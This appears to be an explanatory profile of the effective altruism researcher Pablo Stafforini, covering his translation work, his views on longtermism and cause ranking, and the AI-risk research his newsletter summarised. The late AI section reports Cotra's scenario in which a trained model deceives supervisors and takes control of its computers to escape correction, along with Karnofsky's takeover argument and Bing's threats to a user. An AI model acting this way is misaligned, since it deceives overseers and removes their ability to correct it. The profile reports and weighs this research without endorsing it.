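# Pablo Stafforini on longtermism, cause prioritization and AI risk

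## Who is Pablo Stafforini and what has he written?

Pablo Stafforini is an Argentine researcher, editor and forecaster who has taken part in the effective altruism movement since it began. He works at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence, and previously directed Tlön, a small nonprofit that translates the movement's literature. He has published few long arguments of his own. Most of his public writing is comments on other people's posts, links to their papers, reading lists, encyclopedia entries and a newsletter with a co-author. Some of these reveal much more about his views than others.

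### The ideas behind the work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. A case study in the REF, the British assessment of university research, gives two typical questions, which are what charity would do the most good with a donation and what career would do the most good. People in the movement have reached quite different answers. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, credits it in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria in 2016 alone, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

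Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. When people in Stafforini's circle discuss AI risk, they mostly mean the risk that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe.

Cause prioritization means comparing problems, such as poverty, pandemics or AI risk, to decide which should get more money and work. It is needed because nobody has the resources to solve every problem, as Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues say in the research agenda that Stafforini helped them write for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Effective altruists often compare causes by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money and work a problem already attracts) and tractability (how far extra resources would reduce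 it).

Asteroid strikes and disease in poor countries can be compared on scale, tractability and neglectedness, using figures from Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021). Disease kills millions of people every year, while the chance of an extinction-level asteroid this century is about one in a million, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. They give humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable. With ten billion people in each of those ten million centuries, the expected number of future people is 0.001 × 10 million × 10 billion, or 100 trillion. On tractability, they use an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve the asteroid risk, to one in two million. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that reduction saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.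 The best health charities save about four lives for £10,000, or £2,500 a life. On neglectedness, they argue that others have already taken many of the best opportunities to work on near-term problems.

The ranking depends heavily on counting future people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same deflection system saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each, and the health charities save more than a thousand times as many lives per dollar. Critics also doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. Greaves and colleagues reply that some states of the world, especially extinction, tend to last, so changing their probability has a foreseeable effect on the distant future.

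### From research assistant to Epoch AI

On *About*, a page on his personal site, Stafforini says he became involved in effective altruism when the movement began. A programme posted on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where he writes as Pablo, listed him to give a brief introduction to effective altruism at a meetup in Buenos Aires on 9 August 2014. Around the same time, he was MacAskill's research assistant and did much of the background research for *Doing Good Better* (2015), MacAskill's book introducing the movement to general readers.

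He then turned to reference works. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) grant report, he had by then been project manager and a main author of EA Concepts, an online encyclopedia of the movement's ideas, and a leading editor of Wikipedia articles on the subject. The fund gave him $17,000 to write the first entries of a new encyclopedia, which became the EA Wiki and is built into the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, a second grant of $34,200 paid for him to lead the project for six more months, with an assistant. From March 2022 to March 2023, he and Matthew van der Merwe published *Future Matters*, a newsletter on longtermism and existential risk.

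He is also a member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who put probabilities on future events. His entry in Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, last updated in May 2023, describes him as a philosopher by training and lists two first places and one third place in forecasting tournaments. The group's reputation rests largely on a competition run under the names CSET-Foretell and INFER, which its team won in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up (lower is better). Stafforini was not one of that team's three members, so his tournament placings are the better guide to his own skill.

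In May 2024 he and Laura González Salmerón launched a Spanish-language podcast, *La bisagra de la historia*. The title means "the hinge of history", a phrase longtermists use for the idea that the present is an unusually influential time. The hosts wrote in *Announcing La bisagra de la historia* that they wanted to interview Spanish-speaking experts on some of the most important problems of the century. The first two guests were Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who discussed existential risk from large language models, and José Jaime Villalobos, who discussed how law can protect future generations.

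González Salmerón and Stafforini planned to release an episode of *La bisagra de la historia* every month but did not keep to that schedule. They released their next interview in February 2025, with Laura Sofía Castro, whose organisation tries to reduce violence in Latin America through cognitive behavioural therapy. In March 2025 they released an interview with Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, about how computing power, data and more efficient algorithms drive the abilities of AI models, and whether shortages of energy, chips or data might slow progress.

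Stafforini later joined Sevilla's organisation, Epoch AI. He still introduced himself as director of Tlön when he announced its Spanish site that same month, so the move came afterwards. He is in charge of automating Epoch AI's workflows and, going by his description, the job does not concern what its staff conclude about AI.

### Tlön and the case for translation

Tlön translates online writing on effective altruism, existential risk and global priorities research. Its Spanish translations include Fin Moorhouse's introduction to longtermism and an introduction to utilitarianism by Richard Yetter Chappell, Darius Meissner and MacAskill. It also runs a database of EA translations, a monthly newsletter for Spanish speakers and a news aggregator that follows several hundred blogs, podcasts and other sources.

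The largest single product is altruismoeficaz.net, which Stafforini and two co-authors officially launched on 11 March 2025. *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* (2025) reports a total of more than 650,000 translated words. The site includes the *EA Handbook*, dozens of other well-known articles, hundreds of mostly short entries from the EA Wiki, and a biography of every author. Each article has tags, and each tag is also an encyclopedia entry. The team thought this especially useful in translation because a newcomer may meet an idea that has no other introduction in Spanish.

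Every article and entry also has an audio version. The team tried five text-to-speech services and chose the one that sounded best, although it cost roughly ten times as much as the next best, partly because the cheaper one mispronounced some Spanish words. From then on, they planned to add two to four articles a month, have translations of recent pieces ready within a week of the English, and open sister sites in Arabic, French, Italian, Korean and Japanese. Tlön has since opened the Italian, Korean, Japanese and Turkish collections and is still preparing the Arabic and French ones.

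Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made most of the case for funding this work. On its recommendation, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave Tlön $653,072 to translate and distribute material on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. The grant fell under "capacity building" and was meant to increase the number of people able to work on such risks.

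A member of the responsible team explained the reasoning in *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* (2023). An essay that moved readers in English can reach new readers in French, and its translator achieves some fraction of the original's effect. Translating is easier than writing something equally good, and the translator can use hindsight to pick the one piece in ten or in a hundred that turned out best.

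The same staff member conceded that someone has to distribute the translations, and that readers without English find it harder to act on their interest because many of the movement's jobs and events are in places where they need it. But these readers are also less likely to encounter the ideas elsewhere, so reaching each one matters more. When Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, backed a Czech translation in 2021, he argued that the movement's non-native speakers tend to have unusually good English for their countries, which suggests that the movement is missing equally promising people whose English is ordinary.

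Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in 2018 that the movement should delay most translation and first reach a small number of people with key expertise in person. Open Philanthropy replied that political sensitivity justifies caution in some languages but is a poor reason to delay translation into French, Spanish or Japanese. It agreed with him that quality matters and that translation works best alongside local outreach.

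There is little hard evidence on either side. In a small pilot, one assessor compared Portuguese translations without knowing who had made them, and found no clear difference in quality between those by professionals and those by bilingual members of the movement. This helps decide whom to hire, but it doesn't measure whether anyone reads the translations. The Portuguese-language project described in *Translations the Portuguese experience* drew about 25,000 views a year from a potential public of some 274 million, or roughly one view for every 11,000 people. A few of those readers might still justify the cost if they went on to do important work, as the funders were betting they would. By April 2025, Open Philanthropy had supported such work with about $1,766,000 across more than a dozen languages, according to its *Funding for effective altruism-related translation projects*.

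### What each kind of text can show

Stafforini writes on the EA Forum as Pablo, and his profile has 46 posts from September 2014 to March 2025.

| Kind of post | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers to other people's work | about 25 | Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" (2019) |
| Co-written posts | 12 | nine issues of *Future Matters* |
| Lists and bibliographies | 3 or 4 | EA writings about neighbouring fields and movements (2022) |
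| Questions to readers | 3 | how many lives the US AIDS programme PEPFAR has saved (2022) |
| Other | 2 | the announcement of the Bentham Prize (2020) |
| Essays arguing a case of his own | none, by title | |

The closest thing to an essay is a 2019 post on forum etiquette, which asks whether comment "disclaimers" are necessary. He makes his own arguments in less obvious places. In the application for his first encyclopedia grant, as the Long-Term Future Fund quotes it, he called it "widely accepted" that organising a field's existing research systematically and succinctly has high value. This short argument fits how he has spent much of his time.

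His comments are the best source for his opinions because he uses them to tell a particular person what he thinks, often in a few sentences. On LessWrong, he has written more than 700 comments and about 30 posts. But the comments respond to particular discussions, so they have to be read with care. When he objects to a bad argument against a position, he isn't necessarily endorsing the position, and a remark from 2015 may not be his view now. He is no longer active on the EA Forum, so his comments there may not reflect later changes of mind.

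A linkpost, a forum post that points to a text published elsewhere, shows only that Stafforini thought the text worth reading. In June 2022 he linked to Michael Nielsen's "Notes on effective altruism", which criticizes the movement in several places, and in November 2023 to Scott Alexander's "In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism", so the two texts can't both be read as statements of his own views. Several linkposts on one subject are more informative, because they show where his attention went. Readers valued his linkposts, and by the spring of 2025 his two most popular posts were both links. Readers' votes had by then given him a score of 11,190 for everything he had written on the site.

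Bibliographies involve more judgement, since the compiler decides what to include and how to divide it up. Stafforini gives an outright opinion in a LessWrong post about reference works, where he wrote that Wikipedia showed growing signs of "ideological uniformity" and that a "meta-encyclopedia", a place to find every existing encyclopedia entry on a topic, could help him vary his reading. Passages in the newsletter are harder to attribute to him because he shares authorship with another editor. Unless an issue says who wrote a passage, it is safest to assume only that both editors were content to publish it. Much of each issue also summarises other people's research.

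Encyclopedia entries are weak evidence of his opinions, no matter how much of the text he wrote, because an entry is supposed to describe its subject fairly and other people can revise it. Jonas Vollmer, who advised the Long-Term Future Fund on the first grant, recommended him partly because he seemed unlikely to present one-sided perspectives on topics he felt strongly about. If Vollmer was right, readers should not be able to work out Stafforini's position from an entry. Translations are even weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy said it would probably suggest specific pieces to the translators it paid.

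His personal site needs the same care. Stafforini divides it into notes, quotations and "works", and software generates the "works" pages from his bibliographic files. For example, the page for the Long-Term Future Fund report that announced his grant has a summary labelled as AI-generated. Even the notes can mislead, because his software can insert another author's passage into a note so that it looks the same as text he typed himself.

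## What does he say about the long-term future and which causes to put first?

Stafforini made his most direct claim about ranking causes in a comment in mid-2020. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had just posted a list of problems, including war between great powers, the governance of outer space and malevolent leaders, that might deserve as much work as its established priorities. Replying as Pablo, he suggested adding effective altruism itself. He wrote that protecting the movement should be "a very high priority problem area" because there was a serious risk, "perhaps 15%", that it would end or lose most of its value within a decade.

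### Protecting the movement and checking its grants

He based the number on the political climate, the record of related movements and "other considerations" that he did not name. He also argued that hardly anyone was working on the problem. He knew of only four pieces mainly about it: a forum post, a talk, an unpublished document and an essay that was no longer online. These points address scale and neglectedness, but he said nothing about tractability. An earlier comment by Stafforini suggests one way to lower the risk. He warned that the most radical or disagreeable members of a movement such as effective altruism may end up representing its ideas, and said the movement should spend its resources accordingly.

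A 15% risk over ten years is about 1.6% a year. If that rate held, the movement would have a 56% chance of failing within 50 years. The estimate also implies a rough dollar value for reducing the risk. By Stafforini's account, the movement's funders were giving more than $100 million a year to longtermist causes by 2022, so a project that cut the ten-year risk from 15% to 14% would be worth about $1 million a year for as long as the movement lasted.

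That calculation assumes the money would do no good if the movement failed. Another commenter pointed out that the ideas could survive under a different name. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating charity, said they already did some work on such risks, so the problem may have been less neglected than he thought.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The collapse supports Stafforini's general worry more than the reasons he gave for it, since the damage came from one donor's crimes rather than from politics. It cannot confirm his 15% estimate, which covers the decade to mid-2030, because a movement with a 5% risk of failure and one with a 30% risk could both suffer such a shock and survive. Decline may also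 come slowly. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, some people now view effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade while AI safety grows. If the movement's members went on doing useful work elsewhere, it would be hard to say whether it had failed.

A movement that ranks its own survival among the world's most pressing problems invites an obvious objection. Any institution can argue that its good works depend on its survival, and the people making the argument often have jobs and friends in it. Stafforini's wording partly answers this objection, because he counted a movement that survived but lost most of its value as a failure. But someone, preferably with no stake in the answer, still has to measure that value.

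He made a proposal along these lines in early 2022, after the Future Fund, FTX's longtermist grantmaker, invited the public to suggest projects. He suggested paying people to look back at longtermist grants, made by the Future Fund and by others, and judge which decisions had "stood the test of time". He hoped these evaluations would give each grantmaker a track record, much as forecasting tournaments do for forecasters, and so make grantmaking more meritocratic. In September 2022, a widely read critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community building linked to his proposal. Two months later FTX collapsed and the Future Fund's team resigned.

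Nobody can observe whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction, so evaluators have to judge it by more immediate results. *Review of Past Grants* looks back at a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety. The person who assessed the application replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant again, because it had produced nothing of high quality and because money was unusually plentiful in 2022, partly thanks to FTX. The poor results count against the original decision, but the funding conditions may not, since a sensible grantmaker takes more chances when money is plentiful. A fair track record would have to separate these two reasons, and grantmakers say they lack the time to do that.

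### Odds on the long-term future

Stafforini's personal site has the fullest statement of what he expects and values. In 2015 he took a list of propositions from his friend Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives priority to preventing suffering, and recorded his own probabilities before looking at Tomasik's. He explained many of his answers in *My beliefs*. In November 2020 he revised the numbers in *My beliefs, updated* and said the earlier explanations still largely held.

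| Proposition | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Space colonization will cause net suffering, if it happens | 1% | 10% |
| Intelligence from Earth will colonize the entire galaxy | 10% | 15% |
| Humans will go extinct within millions of years for a reason other than advanced AI | 10% | 40% |
| Effective altruism reduces rather than increases suffering in the far future | 40% | 35% |
| Faster economic growth will cause net suffering in the far future | 55% | 50% |
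| Negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering is the right value system | 1% | 1% |

In 2015 he also put the chance of extinction this century at about 20%. He thought that if humanity survived, the future would probably hold more happiness than suffering, because the agents shaping it would strongly prefer happiness. In his view, suffering is as bad as happiness of the same intensity is good. Together these beliefs imply that extinction would be an enormous loss, which supports the usual longtermist focus on preventing it.

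They also explain his odd-looking answer about effective altruism. He thought the movement would probably increase suffering in the far future, by making it more likely that there will be a far future at all, but he expected it to add even more happiness. That reasoning commits him to the view that creating happy lives is good, and good enough to outweigh the suffering that comes with them. This is a position in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. Someone who thinks we have no reason to create happy people could accept all his forecasts and still reject his conclusion.

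Stafforini's starkest disagreement with Tomasik was partly over wording. Tomasik gave a 71% chance that space colonization would cause net suffering, while Stafforini gave 1%. Stafforini had taken "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness. He gave a 99% chance that colonization would add to the suffering that exists now, which is close to what Tomasik had meant. The two men therefore agreed about the likely facts but differed over whether happiness could make up for the suffering.

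Stafforini also thinks that only conscious experience has value. When someone in an early forum discussion wanted to recognise the rights of plants, he replied that effective altruism is about helping others, and that "others" most naturally means beings for whom things can go well or badly. That includes animals but not ecosystems valued for their own sake.

### Three texts that unsettle the ranking

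Under the name Pablo, he has linked to several texts that make any ranking of causes look less certain. The first was Nick Bostrom's "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy", a 2014 talk that he posted in March 2017. Bostrom, a philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn our priorities rather than just adjust them. He illustrates this with voting, where each step in the reasoning is reasonable and reverses the one before. It seems worth voting to elect the better candidate, but a single vote almost never decides an election. If it did, though, millions of people would benefit, so the tiny chance may be worth taking after all.

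New arguments can also change which causes seem most important. A donor who wants to do the most good might start by helping the poor, then decide that faster technological progress would help more people by bringing a large spacefaring civilization sooner. But if such a civilization could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of its potential, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. Safety then looks more important than speed, and the donor may even want to slow down technologies that are themselves dangerous. Bostrom could not say whether faster economic growth was good or bad on balance, and Stafforini's answer of 50% to a related question shows similar doubt. If one more argument could reverse the ranking, it makes sense to fund more research and to prefer projects that look good from several perspectives.

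Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness", which Stafforini linked to in September 2019, raises the possibility that more research will not settle the matter. An essay by Matthews that Stafforini reposted that December gives the simplest version of this worry. It retells the philosopher James Lenman's story of a fifth-century bandit who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Sparing her could equally have prevented a Hitler, so the two possibilities arguably cancel out. Mogensen is concerned with harder cases, in which there are real but conflicting reasons to expect the later effects to be good or bad.

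He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, a favourite charity of effective altruists, with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. In an example with invented numbers, a donation to the malaria charity does 10 units of good directly, and the same donation to Make-A-Wish does 1. Saving lives also affects population, growth and politics for centuries. In the example, those later effects are worth +1,000 on one reasonable forecast and −1,000 on another, and Make-A-Wish has no such effects. The malaria charity is then 1,009 units ahead on the first forecast and 991 behind on the second. Under the maximality rule, a choice is permissible unless some alternative does better on every reasonable forecast. The rule therefore permits giving to Make-A-Wish, though effective altruists advise donors otherwise.

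Mogensen concluded that no compelling decision theory supports the movement's usual ranking once it accounts for long-term effects and how little we know. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to insist on a single probability for everything. Someone who thinks the two forecasts equally likely can average them, which puts the malaria charity 9 units ahead again. But it is hard to justify exactly even odds, and a slight tilt towards either forecast would outweigh the 9 units. Stafforini's tables use single probabilities, as forecasters usually do. In 2020 he added a column rating how resilient each probability was, which records some of the uncertainty Mogensen describes but doesn't change the probability itself.

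The third text is about when to give. In March 2020 Stafforini linked to an interview with Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who argues that many longtermists should invest their money and let later donors spend it. Later donors should know more, and they should also have more to spend. Most people prefer to consume now, so anyone willing to wait earns a premium, and a donor who cares equally about every generation can collect it. Suppose investments return 5% a year after inflation while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2%. The fund can then do about 3% more good each year, and roughly 19 times as much after a century.

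The case for waiting is weaker if the fund might not survive, if its managers might drift from its purpose, or if this century is unusually dangerous and money is needed now to prevent extinction. Stafforini estimated that if the fund were useful only while effective altruism lasted, and the movement faced a 15% risk of failure every decade, the fund would have about a 20% chance of being useful after a century. The expected gain would fall from 19 times to a little under four, which still favors waiting. 80,000 Hours noted in 2020 that few if any financial vehicles could be expected to last more than 100 years while staying secure and earning good returns.

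Stafforini had argued for part of this himself in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, an interview he published in March 2014. He said that every effective altruist he could think of with a long record of donations had once supported causes they now considered significantly worse. He took this as evidence that more research would find even better causes. The evidence is suggestive, but he was relying on memory, and people can change their minds without getting closer to the truth.

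Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, thought that giving to his best guess in ten years might easily do several times as much good as giving to his best guess now. He did not accept that the high early returns on some aid made giving urgent. He said a cash transfer may help a poor family a great deal at first, but the benefits then spread through the wider economy and grow no faster than that economy does. He wanted donors to spend now on learning which causes were best, so that everyone could choose better later.

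### Global health, animals and reading lists

Much of what he posted does not fit a purely longtermist view. Besides his question about the AIDS programme PEPFAR, he asked in April 2022 which readings belonged in a sequence on global health and development. In 2019 he linked to an account of how that year's Nobel laureates in economics influenced GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poor. His site also has bibliographies on wild animal welfare and on California's Proposition 2, a 2008 law on farm animal confinement. These materials don't show how he would divide a budget between such causes and preventing extinction.

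In *The most important questions and problems*, Stafforini (2017) gathered 18 lists by other people and organisations, with a sentence or so on each. They include 80,000 Hours' top ten problems, research directions for reducing suffering, and physics topics that a donor should fund next. About a third of the lists concern AI. He did not combine them or say which he preferred.

Stafforini's *Courses on longtermism* lists 14 courses on the long-term future and catastrophic risk, including a history course at Yale on global catastrophe since 1750 and one at MIT on safeguarding the future. He sometimes had to get the material released. For example, the philosopher Shelly Kagan notes on the first page of the reading list for his Yale seminar that he made it public at Stafforini's request. The list starts with four chapters of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and then moves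 to the case for longtermism.

He has also posted some smaller aids on the forum. In 2014 he posted a list of effective altruism blogs and a collection of quotations about the movement. In June 2021 he and a co-author released a deck of flashcards for Anki, a program that shows each card again just as the user is likely to forget it. The cards cover key numbers that effective altruists should know, taken from an earlier forum post. His February 2022 bibliography collects what effective altruists have written about other fields and movements. It is the most closely tied to his own argument, since readers could use it to start checking his 15% figure against what happened to similar movements.

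### Which critics to read

In June 2022, Stafforini linked to Michael Nielsen's critical notes, called the essay powerful and copied out passages he had highlighted. Nielsen, a quantum physicist, admires the movement for the good it has done directly and for giving its members a sense of meaning, but he criticises it for being too centralized and for neglecting creative work and other goods that are hard to measure. This last criticism applies to the whole practice of ranking causes, because a ranking tends to favour whatever can be estimated.

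He had taken a different line the year before over an essay by Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Torres argued that longtermism could justify atrocities and mass surveillance, and that favouring work in rich countries over aid to the poor reinforced white supremacy. Joshua Teperowski Monrad had put the essay on a course syllabus, and Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, answered it point by point. Stafforini objected to both decisions, though he called the syllabus otherwise great. He gave two criteria for leaving a text out, which he meant to apply together:

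- The essay uses terms like "white supremacy" in a way that suggests its opponents are white supremacists.
- The author has repeatedly shown bad faith and an unwillingness to discuss honestly.

When someone asked whether repugnant views alone were enough reason not to reply, he said no. His reason was the combination of those views and what he considered decisive evidence of dishonesty. Even then, a sufficiently insightful essay might deserve a reply, but he did not think this one did.

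Monrad disliked the essay's tone but said it had prompted important thoughts in him and other committed longtermists. He wanted people to debate the strongest versions of its criticisms. The philosopher Michael Plant added that an argument can deserve an answer whatever its author's motives, at least if other people take it seriously.

The discussion partly supports Monrad. Torres had objected that longtermists treat a tiny cut in extinction risk as worth thousands of lives today. Belfield replied that the real reductions were larger because good policies might cut the risk by 1–10%. Monrad pointed out that donors can't simply buy such a policy. They might spend $50 million to make an arms control regime 1–5% more likely, so the uncomfortable trade-off remained.

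Torres had also quoted a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation suggesting that saving a life in a rich country could matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Defenders replied that the passage was one paragraph in a 198-page thesis, and that Beckstead was then giving 10% of his graduate stipend to charities fighting global poverty. Neither point settles whether the reasoning is sound, and readers can check the quotation without relying on Torres.

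Stafforini's second criterion concerns the author's record rather than the argument, so it can exclude good objections as well as bad ones. Monrad could have avoided this by assigning another author's version of the same criticisms. In May 2021 the forum's moderators banned Torres for a year over insults and accusations in the same discussion, but said other users could still post Torres's work and argue for it.

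Someone who considers the movement fragile has an extra reason to keep damaging accusations off its reading lists. A sceptic might suspect that this influenced Stafforini, but the Nielsen linkpost is evidence against that, as is a comment he made about Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential writers in his circle. When someone defending Yudkowsky objected that a critic was using predictions Yudkowsky had since disowned, Stafforini replied that disowning a bad prediction does not remove it from one's track record.

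## How does AI risk figure in his writing?

Most of what Stafforini has published about AI risk appeared in *Future Matters*, which he wrote with Matthew van der Merwe. The comments he wrote alone are short and deal more with how people reason about AI than with how dangerous it is.

### A year of *Future Matters*

The first issue, #0, came out on 22 March 2022 and the last, #8, on 21 March 2023. In each issue, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised recent research, listed news and interviewed a researcher. They also released the newsletter as a podcast and in Spanish. AI appears in the titles of seven of the nine issues, but rough counts of the research items in five issues show that the newsletter also covered many other subjects.

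| Issue | Items mainly about AI | Some other subjects | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| #0, March 2022 | 3 of 15 | space governance, volcanoes, world war | Nick Beckstead on funding longtermist projects |
| #3, July 2022 | 7 of 12 | progress studies, the record of futurists | Robert Long on whether AI could be sentient |
| #5, September 2022 | 4 of 15 | climate change, supervolcanoes, island refuges | Ajeya Cotra on AI takeover |
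| #6, December 2022 | 12 of 22 | nuclear war, recovery from collapse | Katja Grace on the case for AI risk |
| #8, March 2023 | 31 of 45 | pandemics, nuclear arms control | Tom Davidson on how fast AI will improve |

Some items mix subjects, so another reader might count a few differently. In *Future Matters* #0, for example, one summary covers risks from both AI and engineered pandemics. Of the remaining issues, #2 featured strategy for nanotechnology, and #4 included both forecasts about AI and an interview on climate change. Issue #7 covered AI timelines, scepticism about AI, and "lock-in" (the possibility that one set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time).

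AI's share of the items rose from a fifth in #0 to more than two-thirds in #8. That may reflect how much material was available as much as the editors' priorities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following March researchers and journalists were writing far more about AI than a year earlier.

Van der Merwe and Stafforini paused *Future Matters* after *#8*, but not because of anything they had concluded about AI. They said in that issue that they were using the newsletter's first anniversary to reflect on the project and decide where to take it, and they promised a separate post asking readers for their views. No further issue followed, and a podcast directory lists the newsletter as "on a break or finished".

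### The arguments they summarised

In mid-2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI ruin", an essay arguing that humanity was doomed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue the goals researchers intend. Yudkowsky thought they would have to solve it on the first try and against a deadline, and he saw no hope in any existing approach.

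*Future Matters* #3 also covered a reply to Yudkowsky from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano agreed that catastrophically dangerous systems could arrive soon and without warning, and that many safety projects missed the important problems. But he thought Yudkowsky's good reasons for doubting that anyone would solve the problems easily did not justify his doubt that anyone would solve them at all.

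In *Future Matters* #8, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy discussed how much time researchers would have to experiment on AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones. He measured AI "takeoff" as the time between systems that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and systems that could automate all of them. If takeoff lasts years, researchers can watch early models deceive people in the laboratory and test remedies. If it lasts months, they may need an agreement to slow down. Davidson expected AI to speed up research on chips and algorithms before it could automate all cognitive tasks, and estimated that this would bring fully capable AI forward by about six years.

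Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no smarter than people. Training a model costs far more than running it, so companies that could train the first human-level system could probably also run hundreds of millions of copies for a year. Those copies could then earn money to pay for more.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, explained why the copies might want to. The editors summarised her report in *Future Matters* #4 and interviewed her in #5. She imagines a company that trains a model to do office and scientific work on a computer. The model learns to predict what will happen on the screen, then to imitate skilled workers, and finally to attempt tasks itself while people reward good results. But people can reward only what looks good to them, so training favours convincing results even when they aren't good.

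In Cotra's scenario, supervisors can check some of the model's work in the laboratory, but after release many copies do research and run businesses faster than anyone can follow. Whether the model pursues reward itself or something else that reward helped it get, it then does better by taking control of its computers than by letting people keep correcting it. The scenario assumes that the company is in a race and does not take deliberate deception seriously. Cotra warned that punishing each lie the company catches may only teach the model to lie more carefully.

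The editors gave critics of these arguments plenty of space in #6. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned each step of the basic argument that superintelligent AI will have goals, that those goals will probably be bad for us, and that the future will therefore be bad. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that much depended on how closely an AI's values would match ours. If the difference were small compared with the differences between people, a world full of AIs might seem a little strange without being a catastrophe. The editors also pointed readers to a rebuttal.

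Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a different objection in an essay in the same issue. They expected people facing AIs with long-term goals to have help from AIs with short-term ones. They thought AI's advantage over people would be greatest in short-term planning, so humans with such help might well keep control. This argument works only if companies can get what they want from systems with short horizons, but Cotra expects companies to train AI on long, difficult projects because those are worth the most.

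Grace also wanted people worried about AI to consider campaigning to slow it down. She pointed out that ethical and safety concerns had held back human gene editing and nuclear power. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that governments and the public did not yet support even modest measures. He compared such a campaign to climate activists in 1950 demanding an immediate ban on cars.

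By #8, the debate included a real product, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had declared its love for a journalist and threatened a user. Karnofsky thought the chatbot was imitating characters from its training text, so its threats were poor evidence of dangerous goals. He was more concerned that companies were rushing to release models they barely understood. According to a survey that Grace analysed, the share of machine-learning researchers who saw at least a 50% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AGI had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

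### What the editors thought

Van der Merwe and Stafforini gave few opinions of their own, but in #3 they wrote that new technologies, among them AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons, account for most existential risk. In #6 they attributed AI risk to the rapid development of more powerful systems alongside "relatively little progress" on making them safe. These remarks are reasonable evidence that both men took AI risk seriously in 2022, though they don't show whether either considered AI a greater risk than pandemics.

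They called Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman's report on AGI and lock-in one of the most important recent contributions to longtermist strategy. It argues that AGI could let institutions pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. The choice of goals would then matter enormously even if people kept control of the technology.

They also agreed with Nick Bostrom that it was "astonishing" how few people were studying whether AI systems could have moral status. A Google engineer had just claimed that one of the company's language models was a person. Robert Long, their guest in #3, distinguished the concern that AI agents could harm humanity from the concern that humans could harm sentient AI. He guessed that dozens of effective altruists worked on technical alignment, but fewer than ten people full time on AI sentience.

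The subject fits Stafforini's view that only conscious experience has value. Derek Shiller's essay, which the editors summarised in the same issue, describes a future in which unconscious machines gradually replace people because they make convincing friends and partners. On Stafforini's view, such a civilisation would have no value, however advanced it became.

### Yudkowsky's record and his own

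Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people relied on Yudkowsky's judgement of AI risk more than his record justified, citing several dramatic forecasts that had failed or looked overconfident. The editors, Van der Merwe and Stafforini, broadly agreed with Garfinkel and suspected that a more systematic study would support him, though they found some objections to his method plausible.

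Stafforini's comment about disowned predictions almost certainly comes from the discussion of Garfinkel's post, which would date it to the summer of 2022. He was answering a user who had noted that about half of Garfinkel's examples were more than 15 years old. Stafforini replied that Yudkowsky's change of mind had "no relevance", since the post did not claim that Yudkowsky still held those views.

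He was right that changing one's mind doesn't erase an error. But people consult a forecaster's record to decide how far to trust him now, so an old failure should count for less if he has since learned from it and changed his methods. Garfinkel had also picked striking failures. These are evidence that Yudkowsky was sometimes badly wrong, but judging how often requires counting his successes too.

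Stafforini seems to want that kind of record. In a LessWrong comment, he said that regular predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, would have shown how well calibrated Yudkowsky was and how he compared with other users. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 70% of the time when he gives a 70% chance. In another exchange, someone recalled Yudkowsky writing in about 2015 or 2016 that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was not the "royal road" to AGI. Stafforini asked to see the post before he would count it against Yudkowsky.

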